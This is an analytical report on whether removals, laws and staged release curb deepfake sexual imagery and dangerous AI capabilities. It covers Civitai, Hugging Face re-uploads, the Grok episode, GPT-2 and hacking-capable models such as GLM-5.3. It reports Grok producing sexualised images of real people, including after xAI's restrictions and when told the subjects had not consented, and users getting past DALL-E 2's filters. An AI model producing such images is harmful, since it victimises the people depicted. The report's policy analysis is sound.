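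### GitHub's 2024 rule and DeepFaceLab

In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (18 April 2024), GitHub proposed banning projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" using synthetic media for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or disinformation. The rule took effect after a comment period that ended on 20 May.

In GitHub's public discussion *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, one commenter objected that exempting Stable Diffusion would leave the policy largely ineffective because the model was a very common way to make deepfakes. GitHub confirmed that general-purpose tools were exempt. It wanted to limit access to tools "configured for harm to a mass audience", a more modest aim than stopping deepfakes.

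Accounts conflict on whether GitHub removed DeepFaceLab, the program behind many of the videos on MrDeepFakes. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* lists it among the repositories that GitHub removed, but the center was celebrating the result of its own campaign. In the GitHub discussion, DeepFaceLab's maintainer wrote that the project would be removed in three days. GitHub replied that it hoped he would keep the project public and offered him more time. He then said that support staff had told him to remove his links to MrDeepFakes.

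The discussion therefore shows that the project was threatened with removal and given a condition for avoiding it, but does not show that GitHub deleted it. The maintainer may also have closed or archived the project himself. An archived GitHub project is read-only, but people can still copy it.

GitHub's demand about the links may have mattered more than what happened to the code, which already had many forks. The links led newcomers from a program to a forum that taught them to make sexual deepfakes with the program. When GitHub enforces the rule, it now considers a project's external links and the kind of support its maintainers give.

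The maintainer also said he would withhold a new face-replacement tool from the public and offer it only to "VIP customers". If he did, that reduced free access to the new tool, but he could not take back the old one.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 without Runway

Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, almost two years after publishing it, but the model remained easy to obtain through other people's copies. More than two years after its release, version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month, which must have come from these copies because the original was gone. Automated systems may account for many of the downloads, so the figure doesn't measure how many people used the model.

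*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models whose uploaders advertised purposes that hosts prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. Of the 22,135 that named a base model, 4,812 (22%) named Stable Diffusion 1 or 2. The collection runs from October 2022 to May 2026 and includes many models that predate the withdrawal of version 1.5. The count is therefore evidence of how many models had been built on version 1.5, but it doesn't show how many people still build on it.

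A developer can do more about companies that use its models openly than about people who run them at home, because the companies have a business to protect and lawyers can contact them. Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the site responded by removing Stability AI's core models from its online image generator.

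### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018, so it was partly the product of a removal. It closed in May 2025 with a notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, saying that a "critical service provider" had cut it off. The notice ruled out a relaunch but did not name the provider or explain why it had cut off the site.

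This is the only case here with a proper before-and-after measurement. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied 4chan and two other forums, which it calls Website A and Website B, from November 2024 to September 2025. It looked for a change after 28 April 2025, when the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent. MrDeepFakes closed a week later, so the study treats the two events as one.

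The difficulty is knowing what would have happened otherwise. For each deepfake subforum, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other pornographic subforums on the same site. The effect in week *t* is

gap(*t*) = *Y*(*t*) − [*w*₁*X*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*X*₂(*t*) + …]

where *Y* is the number of posts in the deepfake subforum, each *X* is the number in another subforum, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The researchers chose weights that kept the gap small before 28 April. If the mix then predicts 900 posts in a week and the deepfake subforum has 1,500, the gap is 600.

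To judge whether a gap could be chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other 26 subforums as if it had been the affected one. Website A's deepfake subforum departed the furthest of the 27 from its earlier pattern, which gives *p* = 1/27, or 0.037.

| Forum and type of post | Average weekly gap | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
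| Website B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The 4chan comparison had only ten boards, so its p-value could not be lower than 0.100. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86.1% asked for sexual fakes, most of them apparently of private individuals.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. Their study is good evidence that activity on these forums did not fall, but weaker evidence that users of MrDeepFakes caused the rise. Activity on Website A began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, well before either event. The researchers suggest that users may have been anticipating the law, or that a British enforcement deadline that month contributed. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its recovery is hard to separate from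 the effect of the law.

AI tools were also improving quickly in 2025, which would increase deepfake posts but have little effect on ordinary pornography. The method would count this difference as an effect of the law and the closure.

The size of the rise is another reason to doubt that it came mostly from MrDeepFakes. That site had 48,734 posts when researchers collected its pages in late 2023, or about 160 a week since it opened. Website A alone gained more than four times as many. Posts on the two sites aren't equivalent, and MrDeepFakes may have been busier in its last years, but relocation alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 737.

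The study does not measure what users lost when the site closed, such as its guides and technical help. A newcomer in June 2025 could still request a fake elsewhere, but may have found it harder to learn how to make one.

### How Civitai came to ban real people

Civitai took its first step on 23 April 2025, when it banned several kinds of sexual content under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site also stopped people from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find.

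Despite these concessions, Civitai announced in May that its card processor was cutting it off. Card payments would stop on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users would then be unable to buy the site's currency by card or start new memberships.

On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people, including non-sexual ones and fan art of film characters. It cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. It also said the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be complete within the week. Civitai had known about the abuse for years, and the deadline suggests that payment companies influenced the timing more than lawmakers did.

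The usual figure of 35,000 affected models is probably too low. It comes from *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, who stopped counting in December 2024. They added a note on 27 May that all the models in their study would be removed. In a separate study, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic found 33,804 adapters of real people among 221,304 items on the site. Wagner and Cetinic's later list of deleted models had at least 50,000 entries, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

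### Where Civitai's models went

Users had started saving models before the ban. Almost half of the models that Wang and colleagues date to April 2025 arrived on a single archive site on 24 April, the day after Civitai's first rule change. A bulk copy by archivists fits this one-day jump better than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that developers were migrating to a less strict platform. New models of this kind also kept appearing on Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

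The archivists did not save everything. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than the archivists had expected, and that one of them said "many thousands" could no longer be backed up. A prolific maker of NCII complained on Telegram of being personally affected by the removals. These are only two comments, but neither person had a reason to flatter Civitai.

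By July, users had uploaded over 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, about 10% of the 50,000 on Wagner and Cetinic's list. The uploads had generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find them. A separate index matched the old names to the new files. The 10% includes only the copies that 404 Media could find through this index. The copies may also have restored more than 10% of the models' use, since archivists had good reason to save the most popular models first.

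More than a week after that report, the models were still up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer then sent Hugging Face a list of links, and by 24 July the company had removed some of them. Others remained, as did the accounts of the most prolific uploaders. Nobody appears to have tracked how long all 5,000 models stayed up.

Wang and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, people could still reach 997 models through the archive site after Civitai had removed them. Most of the models in their study are not of real people, so this isn't a count of surviving deepfake adapters. They also traced the archive's links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, which came from only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories holding these files had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users, but few people would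 recognise a file in such a repository as something to report.

Hugging Face could search for these files itself. Civitai gives each file a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, and the archivists' index uses the same codes. A host with a list of deleted models could check its own files against their fingerprints, and Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share such lists. This search would miss altered files, but most archivists want exact copies.

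Payment companies could also put pressure on a second host. After the May ban, many creators moved to a competitor, Tensor.Art, according to 404 Media (2025). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July for the same reason. Such pressure would have much less effect on volunteers who share files for free.

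Of these removals, Civitai's ban is the most likely to have reduced the use of particular models. It covered the largest public collection at once, many files did not reappear where anyone could easily find them, and a major alternative soon closed. But people had already downloaded the models nearly 15 million times, and activity on the three forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied stayed high through the summer. One reason may be that single-photo editing doesn't need an adapter of the victim.

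Withdrawing DeepNude and Stable Diffusion 1.5 seems mostly to have changed where people got the files. It is uncertain whether DeepFaceLab was removed at all.

### Whom the laws reach

By December 2026, several laws covered different people along the path from developer to user. Mai and colleagues describe most of the American and British ones:

| Law | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
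| TAKE IT DOWN Act, United States | People who publish images, and platforms | Publishing NCII, whether real or AI-made; platforms must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Developers of image generators | Generators used for deepfakes, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Owners of websites, software and services | Letting users nudify an identifiable person, unless this takes substantial skill |
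| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developers and distributors | Systems whose sole purpose is to make illegal sexual imagery |
| England and Wales, several acts | Users, toolmakers and platforms | Making or sharing NCII; generators made for that purpose; platforms' duty to remove illegal images |
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Providers and professional users | Systems that make NCII or child sexual abuse material, under the conditions below |

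The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not punish someone who makes a sexual fake but does not share it. The Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal process, so the forum study, which ended in September 2025, could not test the 48-hour removal rule.

The duty also applies to images, and an adapter is not obviously an image. Official guidance in the United States and Britain treats data that someone can convert into an image, such as a zip file, as equivalent to the image. Mai and colleagues consider whether this could extend to model weights. The comparison is doubtful, because a zip file contains a particular picture, whereas a model can produce countless new ones. Until a court or lawmaker settles the question, a host's legal duty to delete adapters will be less clear than its duty to delete pictures.

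Laws about tools often depend on purpose. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute a generator intended for child sexual abuse imagery, and it has a related offence for NCII generators. A general model such as Heron would probably not be covered even if it could produce such images, though someone who fine-tuned it specifically for abuse could be committing an offence. Minnesota's exception for skilled work has a similar effect, since it means the law applies more clearly to a service with an upload button than to a file of weights.

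The European Union's ban on nudification apps goes further. EU governments approved it on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and it became law as part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

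The AI Act ban, reproduced in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended for this purpose, or if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without "significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A business that uses a system breaks the rule only if it does so to make such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately, so national criminal law applies to someone who makes such images of a colleague at home.

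An ordinary photo editor that undresses people on request could break the ban even if its maker advertises it for holiday pictures. The ban is harder to apply to open weights, because it covers AI systems and a file of weights can't be used without other software. If Larkfield published Heron with a filter that users can switch off, a regulator would have to decide whether the filter was adequate and whether switching it off was a significant modification. It is also unclear whether a host that only stores other people's uploads places them on the market.

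Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the limit, so a nudify service with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000. Collecting even that from an operator outside the EU could be difficult.

The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). For open models, the most important question the guidelines could settle is whether adding a downloaded adapter counts as a significant technical modification. If it does not, developers may be held responsible for what their models can do once users combine them with adapters that anyone can find.

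## Whether the harm would have come anyway

A family tree can show that an abusive adapter descends from Stable Diffusion, but not what its maker would have done if Stability AI had kept the weights private. They might have used an older face-swap program, waited for another company's model or given up. Estimating the harm a release caused therefore means comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without it.

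Suppose people use Larkfield's Heron to victimise 100 people a month. Without Heron, people using older tools would have victimised 40 a month, and another company releases an equally good model six months after Heron. Heron accounts for 60 extra victims a month for six months, or 360. If the rival model had taken three years to appear, the total would be 2,160. Both totals assume that Heron's early start has no lasting effect. If its first users build a library of adapters and a community that teaches newcomers, the number of victims may remain higher than it would have been without Heron, even after the rival model appears.

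### Six steps, applied to August 2022

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the misuse that open-weight models add beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. It assesses this risk in six steps adapted from computer security, and applies them to altered sexual images in general. The same steps can be applied to the release of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022.

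The first step is to specify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the threat comes from individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who make sexual images of public figures or people they know. They have a gaming computer and little money.

The existing risk was already considerable. People had long made sexual fakes in Photoshop, face-swap programs were almost five years old, and DeepNude's code had circulated since 2019. One Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. But Kamachee and colleagues point out that Photoshop took time and skill, while earlier image generators were unreliable and often produced obviously artificial results.

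In 2022, existing defences mostly dealt with finished pictures. Social media platforms could delete them, and a non-profit called StopNCII coordinated the removal of known images across platforms. Little prevented anyone from running the software at home, and removing known images works less well when a generator can produce a new picture for each one deleted.

The fourth step is to look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues emphasise fine-tuning, because once someone shares a model fine-tuned on a particular person, a beginner can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Such fine-tuning was still only a prospect at Stable Diffusion's release, but DreamBooth made it practical within weeks.

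The statistics from the following years are limited evidence of Stable Diffusion's effect. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 400% rise between 2022 and 2023 in discussion threads about making sexual fakes of private individuals. They also cite a rise in reports involving generative AI to the main American hotline for child exploitation, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Neither figure is broken down by software, and the hotline's reports include grooming guides as well as images. The larger problem is that both figures compare one year with the year before, rather than with the same year without Stable Diffusion.

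Offenders' choice of tools is better evidence. Thorn found that variants of version 1.5 were still the most popular option in dark-web abuse communities two years after its release. Those offenders could have used face-swap programs or DeepNude's code, so the model presumably gave them something the older tools did not.

The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues think society generally can't stop the spread of image models that run on a laptop or phone, but can act against models tailored for abuse. Civitai later did so by banning models of real people. In August 2022 Stability AI also had options that it lost once it released its model, such as filtering the training data or running a longer trial.

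The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties, the largest of which is how soon someone else would have published a comparable model. If only Stability AI had held back, Runway might have released the model anyway, as it did with version 1.5. If all the partners had held back, another group would have had to pay for the training. The research and code were already public, and outsiders took about five to 12 months to rebuild voice systems from published papers. A delay of several months to a year or two seems plausible for an image model, but nobody can check this.

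Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose a "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and that it looks difficult to defend against. Several of them worked at companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. They found that the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, but that was in February 2024, when models were much worse at hacking. They also examined seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and judged only one complete.

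A marginal-risk estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose each of five successive models increases abuse by 20% over the one before. Each developer can compare its release only with the previous model and say that it added fairly little, but after all five releases abuse has risen by almost 150%, since 1.2⁵ is about 2.49.

### DALL-E 2 and Grok

Closed models are another possible baseline. DALL-E 2 came out about four months before Stable Diffusion and ran only on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI filtered training data and prompts, checked finished images, and required users to register. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of particular people on a large scale.

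That record is encouraging, but it is partly due to the availability of Stable Diffusion. From August 2022, anyone whose request DALL-E 2 blocked could switch to that model, so few people had a reason to keep trying to get around OpenAI's filters. Outsiders also could not see what OpenAI's customers requested.

Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a very different record. Its image editor was built into X, Musk's social network, where users could reply to a woman's photo and tell Grok to put her in a bikini.

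| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X offers users a feature for altering real photographs |
| 5–6 January 2026 | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours |
| 7 January | 7,751 sexualised images in one hour |
| 9 January | X limits the feature to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |

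The hourly counts come from Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher. According to NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*, she downloaded every image that Grok posted in reply to users during one hour each day and ran software on them to detect nudity or undress. Most of the sexualised images showed people in swimwear or underwear. The software could not determine whether the people shown had consented, so the counts do not measure NCII exactly.

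The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total at about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The Independent reports that the group classified a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images. The estimate averages roughly 11,400 an hour, well above Oh's busiest hour, possibly because Oh counted only Grok's public replies. The group also estimated that 23,338 of the images depicted minors. That figure must rest on about 100 sampled images, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth either way. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the group did not examine the original photographs or determine consent.

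Despite these uncertainties, the Grok case shows that keeping weights private does not prevent mass abuse. OpenAI used its ability to refuse requests from the start, whereas xAI gave millions of people free access to an image editor with weak safeguards.

The episode also suggests that not everyone would have found another tool. Nudify sites and open-weight models had been available for years, yet TechSpot reports that Grok produced 6,700 images an hour, while the other leading websites for such content averaged 79 similar images an hour between them. Grok would probably not have produced 85 times as many if existing tools had already met the demand.

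The ratio of 85 probably greatly overstates the difference in total output. ISD's count of visits to 31 nudify sites averages about 28,000 an hour, so 79 images an hour cannot plausibly include everything people made there in private. Many of Grok's images were also milder than those from a typical nudify site. Still, it is very unlikely that most of the people who typed a one-line reply on X would otherwise have paid for a nudify service or installed Stable Diffusion.

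### What xAI changed

X's first restriction took effect on 9 January, two days after the highest count. On X, the bot told most users they needed a subscription to generate or edit images. NBC News found that same morning that the number of sexualised images in the bot's replies had fallen dramatically. But reporters could still use the separate Grok app, the website and a Grok tab inside X to digitally undress a person who had agreed to the test. Critics called the paid limit "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

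The second change also applied to paying users. The company said it had taken "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing real people into clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). DW reports that X also began blocking some images based on the user's location.

These measures did not end the abuse. Months later, NBC News found dozens of sexualised images of real women posted to X over the previous month. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still sexualised people when users said the subjects had not consented. NBC's manual review cannot be compared directly with an automated count of thousands of images an hour, but public output on X had clearly dropped a great deal.

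Stability AI had no equivalent option in 2022. With a closed service, the more likely obstacle is the company's unwillingness to act. X restricted the feature only after 11 days and heavy pressure from governments. Regulators may also lack the power to force a company to act. Ofcom said that British law did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Its investigation of X itself reached the decision stage in October 2026.

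### Is restraint pointless once one model is out?

A developer might still see no reason to make its model safer. If Wan is already on thousands of computers, people who want abusive videos can use it whatever the next company does, and a safer model only disadvantages legitimate users. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and offer three main replies.

Early choices have lasting effects. The first widely available models shape what users expect and what other programmers build. People still use models trained on the original LAION dataset, for example, long after the release of the cleaned version. This is a good reason to be careful with a first release, but a weaker one for a company that comes later, because users who already have thousands of adapters for an unsafeguarded model may ignore a safer one, as many did with Stable Diffusion 2.

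Another reply is that offenders with little skill, many of them minors, may give up if the easiest tool refuses. The Grok case supports this, since its output changed so much with how easy it was to use, while the alternatives stayed the same. The argument does not apply to skilled people who supply others, such as the volunteers on 4chan.

The third compares deepfakes with online piracy, where illegal copies also remain available to anyone determined enough. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Smith, who concluded that removing pirate links from search results increases legal sales by 11% to 14%. They also cite research by Danaher and colleagues in which people moved to legal sources when search engines ranked pirate sites lower.

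These results support the general claim that inconvenience changes behaviour, but they do not show how much abuse it would prevent. A 12% rise in sales could mean a large or small percentage fall in piracy, depending on how much piracy there was before. If a shop's legal sales rise from 100 to 112 and each new sale replaces an illegal download, the 12 lost downloads are a 24% fall if there were 50 before, but a 3% fall if there were 400. Film pirates can also pay for the film instead, but someone who wants a sexual fake of a classmate has no lawful substitute. They must either give up or find another tool, and the piracy studies do not show which is more common.

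Another difference is that a pirate has to find a new file for every film, so search restrictions get in the way each time, while a person who has downloaded an image model can keep using it on new victims without searching again. The comparison fits nudify websites better than model weights, because a website's customers have to return to it for each picture.

The piracy studies also concern access to existing copies, whereas a developer is deciding whether to publish something new. Abusers' continued moves to better models, such as Flux and Wan, are more relevant to that decision. If the older tools had been good enough, these newer releases would have made little difference. The argument that restraint is pointless is therefore strongest for a model no better or easier to use than those already available, and weakest for the first open model with a new ability.

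### The benefits of open release

Withholding weights also has drawbacks, because much of the research on preventing abuse depends on them. Creţu and colleagues could test whether fine-tuning restores a missing concept because they had Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Abdalla and colleagues needed version 1.5 to train a model that resists fine-tuning. Researchers who build deepfake detectors can also generate as many test images as they need from a model on their own computers. With a closed model, the developer's filters may block such work, and the developer may retire the model before anyone can repeat the experiment.

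Open weights also let small companies build products without paying for the original training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 language models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. A hospital or law firm can adapt an open model without sending confidential records to another company, and the developer does not decide alone what every user may create. Kapoor and colleagues note, among other limits, that weights without the training data are not enough for many kinds of research and that open models do little about concentration in the chip industry.

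Many people use released models for lawful creative work. About two thirds of the Stable Diffusion 1 variants on Civitai are not sexual, and some of the sexual ones are also lawful because they depict invented adults or people who consented. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs nearly the same abilities to make consensual and abusive images, so safeguards against one will often restrict the other. They argue for safeguards instead of a ban, and don't conclude that open-weight models do more harm than good.

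The marginal-risk framework cannot settle this trade-off because, as Kapoor and colleagues state, it has no way to weigh a release's added benefits against its added risk, or to count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. For Stable Diffusion, the benefits went mainly to artists, researchers and companies, while much of the harm fell on women who had never used it. Many of those benefits did not depend on the model's ability to produce sexual images. An architect who sketches buildings with it would have lost little from a filter on sexual training data, though an illustrator who draws people might have lost more, as with version 2.0.

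## What this means for staged release of more capable models

An open release can be delayed briefly and still provide many of its benefits. An architect loses little if a new image model arrives three months later, and until then the developer can still correct the model or decide to keep its weights private. OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at this kind of delay with its language model GPT-2.

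On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (learned numerical values). It held back the larger versions because people might use them to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million on 20 August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, 264 days after the first.

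Between releases, OpenAI watched online communities for people discussing or planning misuse and shared the larger versions with outside researchers. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the text a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next larger version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI's detection software recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and the company had found no strong evidence of misuse.

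While OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, other people were rebuilding it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own version in June and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after people at OpenAI and elsewhere argued against it. On 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model. They said it cost about $50,000 in rented computing to train. People could therefore download a similar model for the last 75 days that OpenAI withheld its own.

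It's unclear whether the delay prevented anything. GPT-2 may never have been useful enough to spammers, who could already write spam cheaply, in which case an immediate release would have done no harm. But OpenAI did not know this in February, and it could have stopped at any of the four steps if the results had been worse.

### Six levels of access

Solaiman's 2023 paper places models on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The steps in between are, in order, gradual or staged release, hosted access (people use the model on the developer's website), API access and downloadable weights. A fully open release includes the training data and code.

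The paper puts GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion in the same staged category, although GPT-2's stage lasted nine months and Stable Diffusion's lasted 12 days. A stage therefore needs a fuller description, including who gets access, to what, and for how long. Developers now also combine levels of access. A company may offer a model with strict safeguards to everyone and a less restricted version only to organisations it has vetted. It can tighten either kind of access later, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

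### How much time a stage can buy

Let *S* be the length of the stage and *T* the time to substitute, both counted from the announcement. Without a stage, everyone would get the ability on the first day. With one, they get it when the stage ends or when someone else publishes a comparable model, whichever comes first. The extra time is therefore

*D* ≤ min(*S*, *T*)

Staged release can provide less protection than intended, because a leak gives the model early to anyone who finds the file, and some of the people with early access may be careless or malicious.

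| Release | Stage, *S* | Time to substitute, *T* | Most extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 264 days | 189 days | 189 days |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | 12 days | Longer than the stage | About 7 days, because of the leak |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Over 140 days | About 140 days | About 140 days |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | About 11 days | Probably longer than the stage | About 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | 12 days | Already available | Little or none |

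The last three are language models that can find and exploit software flaws. Their rows cover only that ability, and what counts as comparable is disputable in each case.

Nobody can know *T* in advance, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated it for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* identifies the closed model whose performance an open model matches and counts the months between their releases. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February.

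AISI also used "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack on its own. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

The estimate fits the leading open model better than open models in general. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on the 32-step range than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best of its time. AISI tested only a few ranges and made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller.

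*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used different tests and also found that the model's hacking ability matches that of Opus 4.6. But it puts GLM-5.2's overall ability six months behind, level with that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A developer that delays a model because of one dangerous skill therefore needs to estimate how soon open models will match that skill, since they may catch up faster in it than they do overall.

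The value of the time depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose Larkfield moves from pictures to code and builds a model that can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. It gives early access to the companies that maintain this software, and together they fix 150 flaws a month.

| Larkfield's stage | Time to substitute | Extra time | Flaws fixed before wide access |
|---|---|---|---|
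| 11 days | 4 months | 11 days | About 55 |
| 3 months | 4 months | 3 months | 450 |
| 12 months | 4 months | 4 months | 600 |
| 12 months | 7 months | 7 months | All 1,000 |

In the third row, the last eight months of the stage mostly inconvenience Larkfield's own customers. If the software companies had no early access, or did nothing with it, every figure in the last column would be close to zero.

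### Mythos Preview and its substitute

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic held it back because of a sudden improvement in writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of a computer. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times.

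Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a rival closed model, nearly matched Mythos Preview. It completed AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Axios concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But GPT-5.5 ran only on OpenAI's servers, so it gave attackers less freedom than a downloadable model would.

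The first downloadable model that Anthropic considered similar was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, 59 days after the release of GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai only trained GLM-5.2 further, on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks. By Z.ai's measurement, this raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, from 24.4% to 54.4%. A substitute can therefore appear quickly if a nearly good enough base model is already public, much as an unofficial encoder soon completed ByteDance's voice model.

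Whether GLM-5.3 really matched Mythos Preview depends on the test:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known browser flaws | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 | Anthropic |
| Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% | Anthropic |
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
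| ExploitBench score | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Attack-development tasks in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Z.ai |

The first two rows come from a table of Anthropic's results reproduced in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), and the others come from the Reuters report by Baptista and Chen. With 410 attempts, a difference of six could easily be chance. On these tests, GLM-5.3 was about level with the model Anthropic had withheld in April but well behind that model's successor, Mythos 5, at turning flaws into attacks. Z.ai's figures also suggest that the gap widens when the models have more time. When Z.ai extended the test from two hours to six, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 66 more.

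Longer attacks remained difficult too. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

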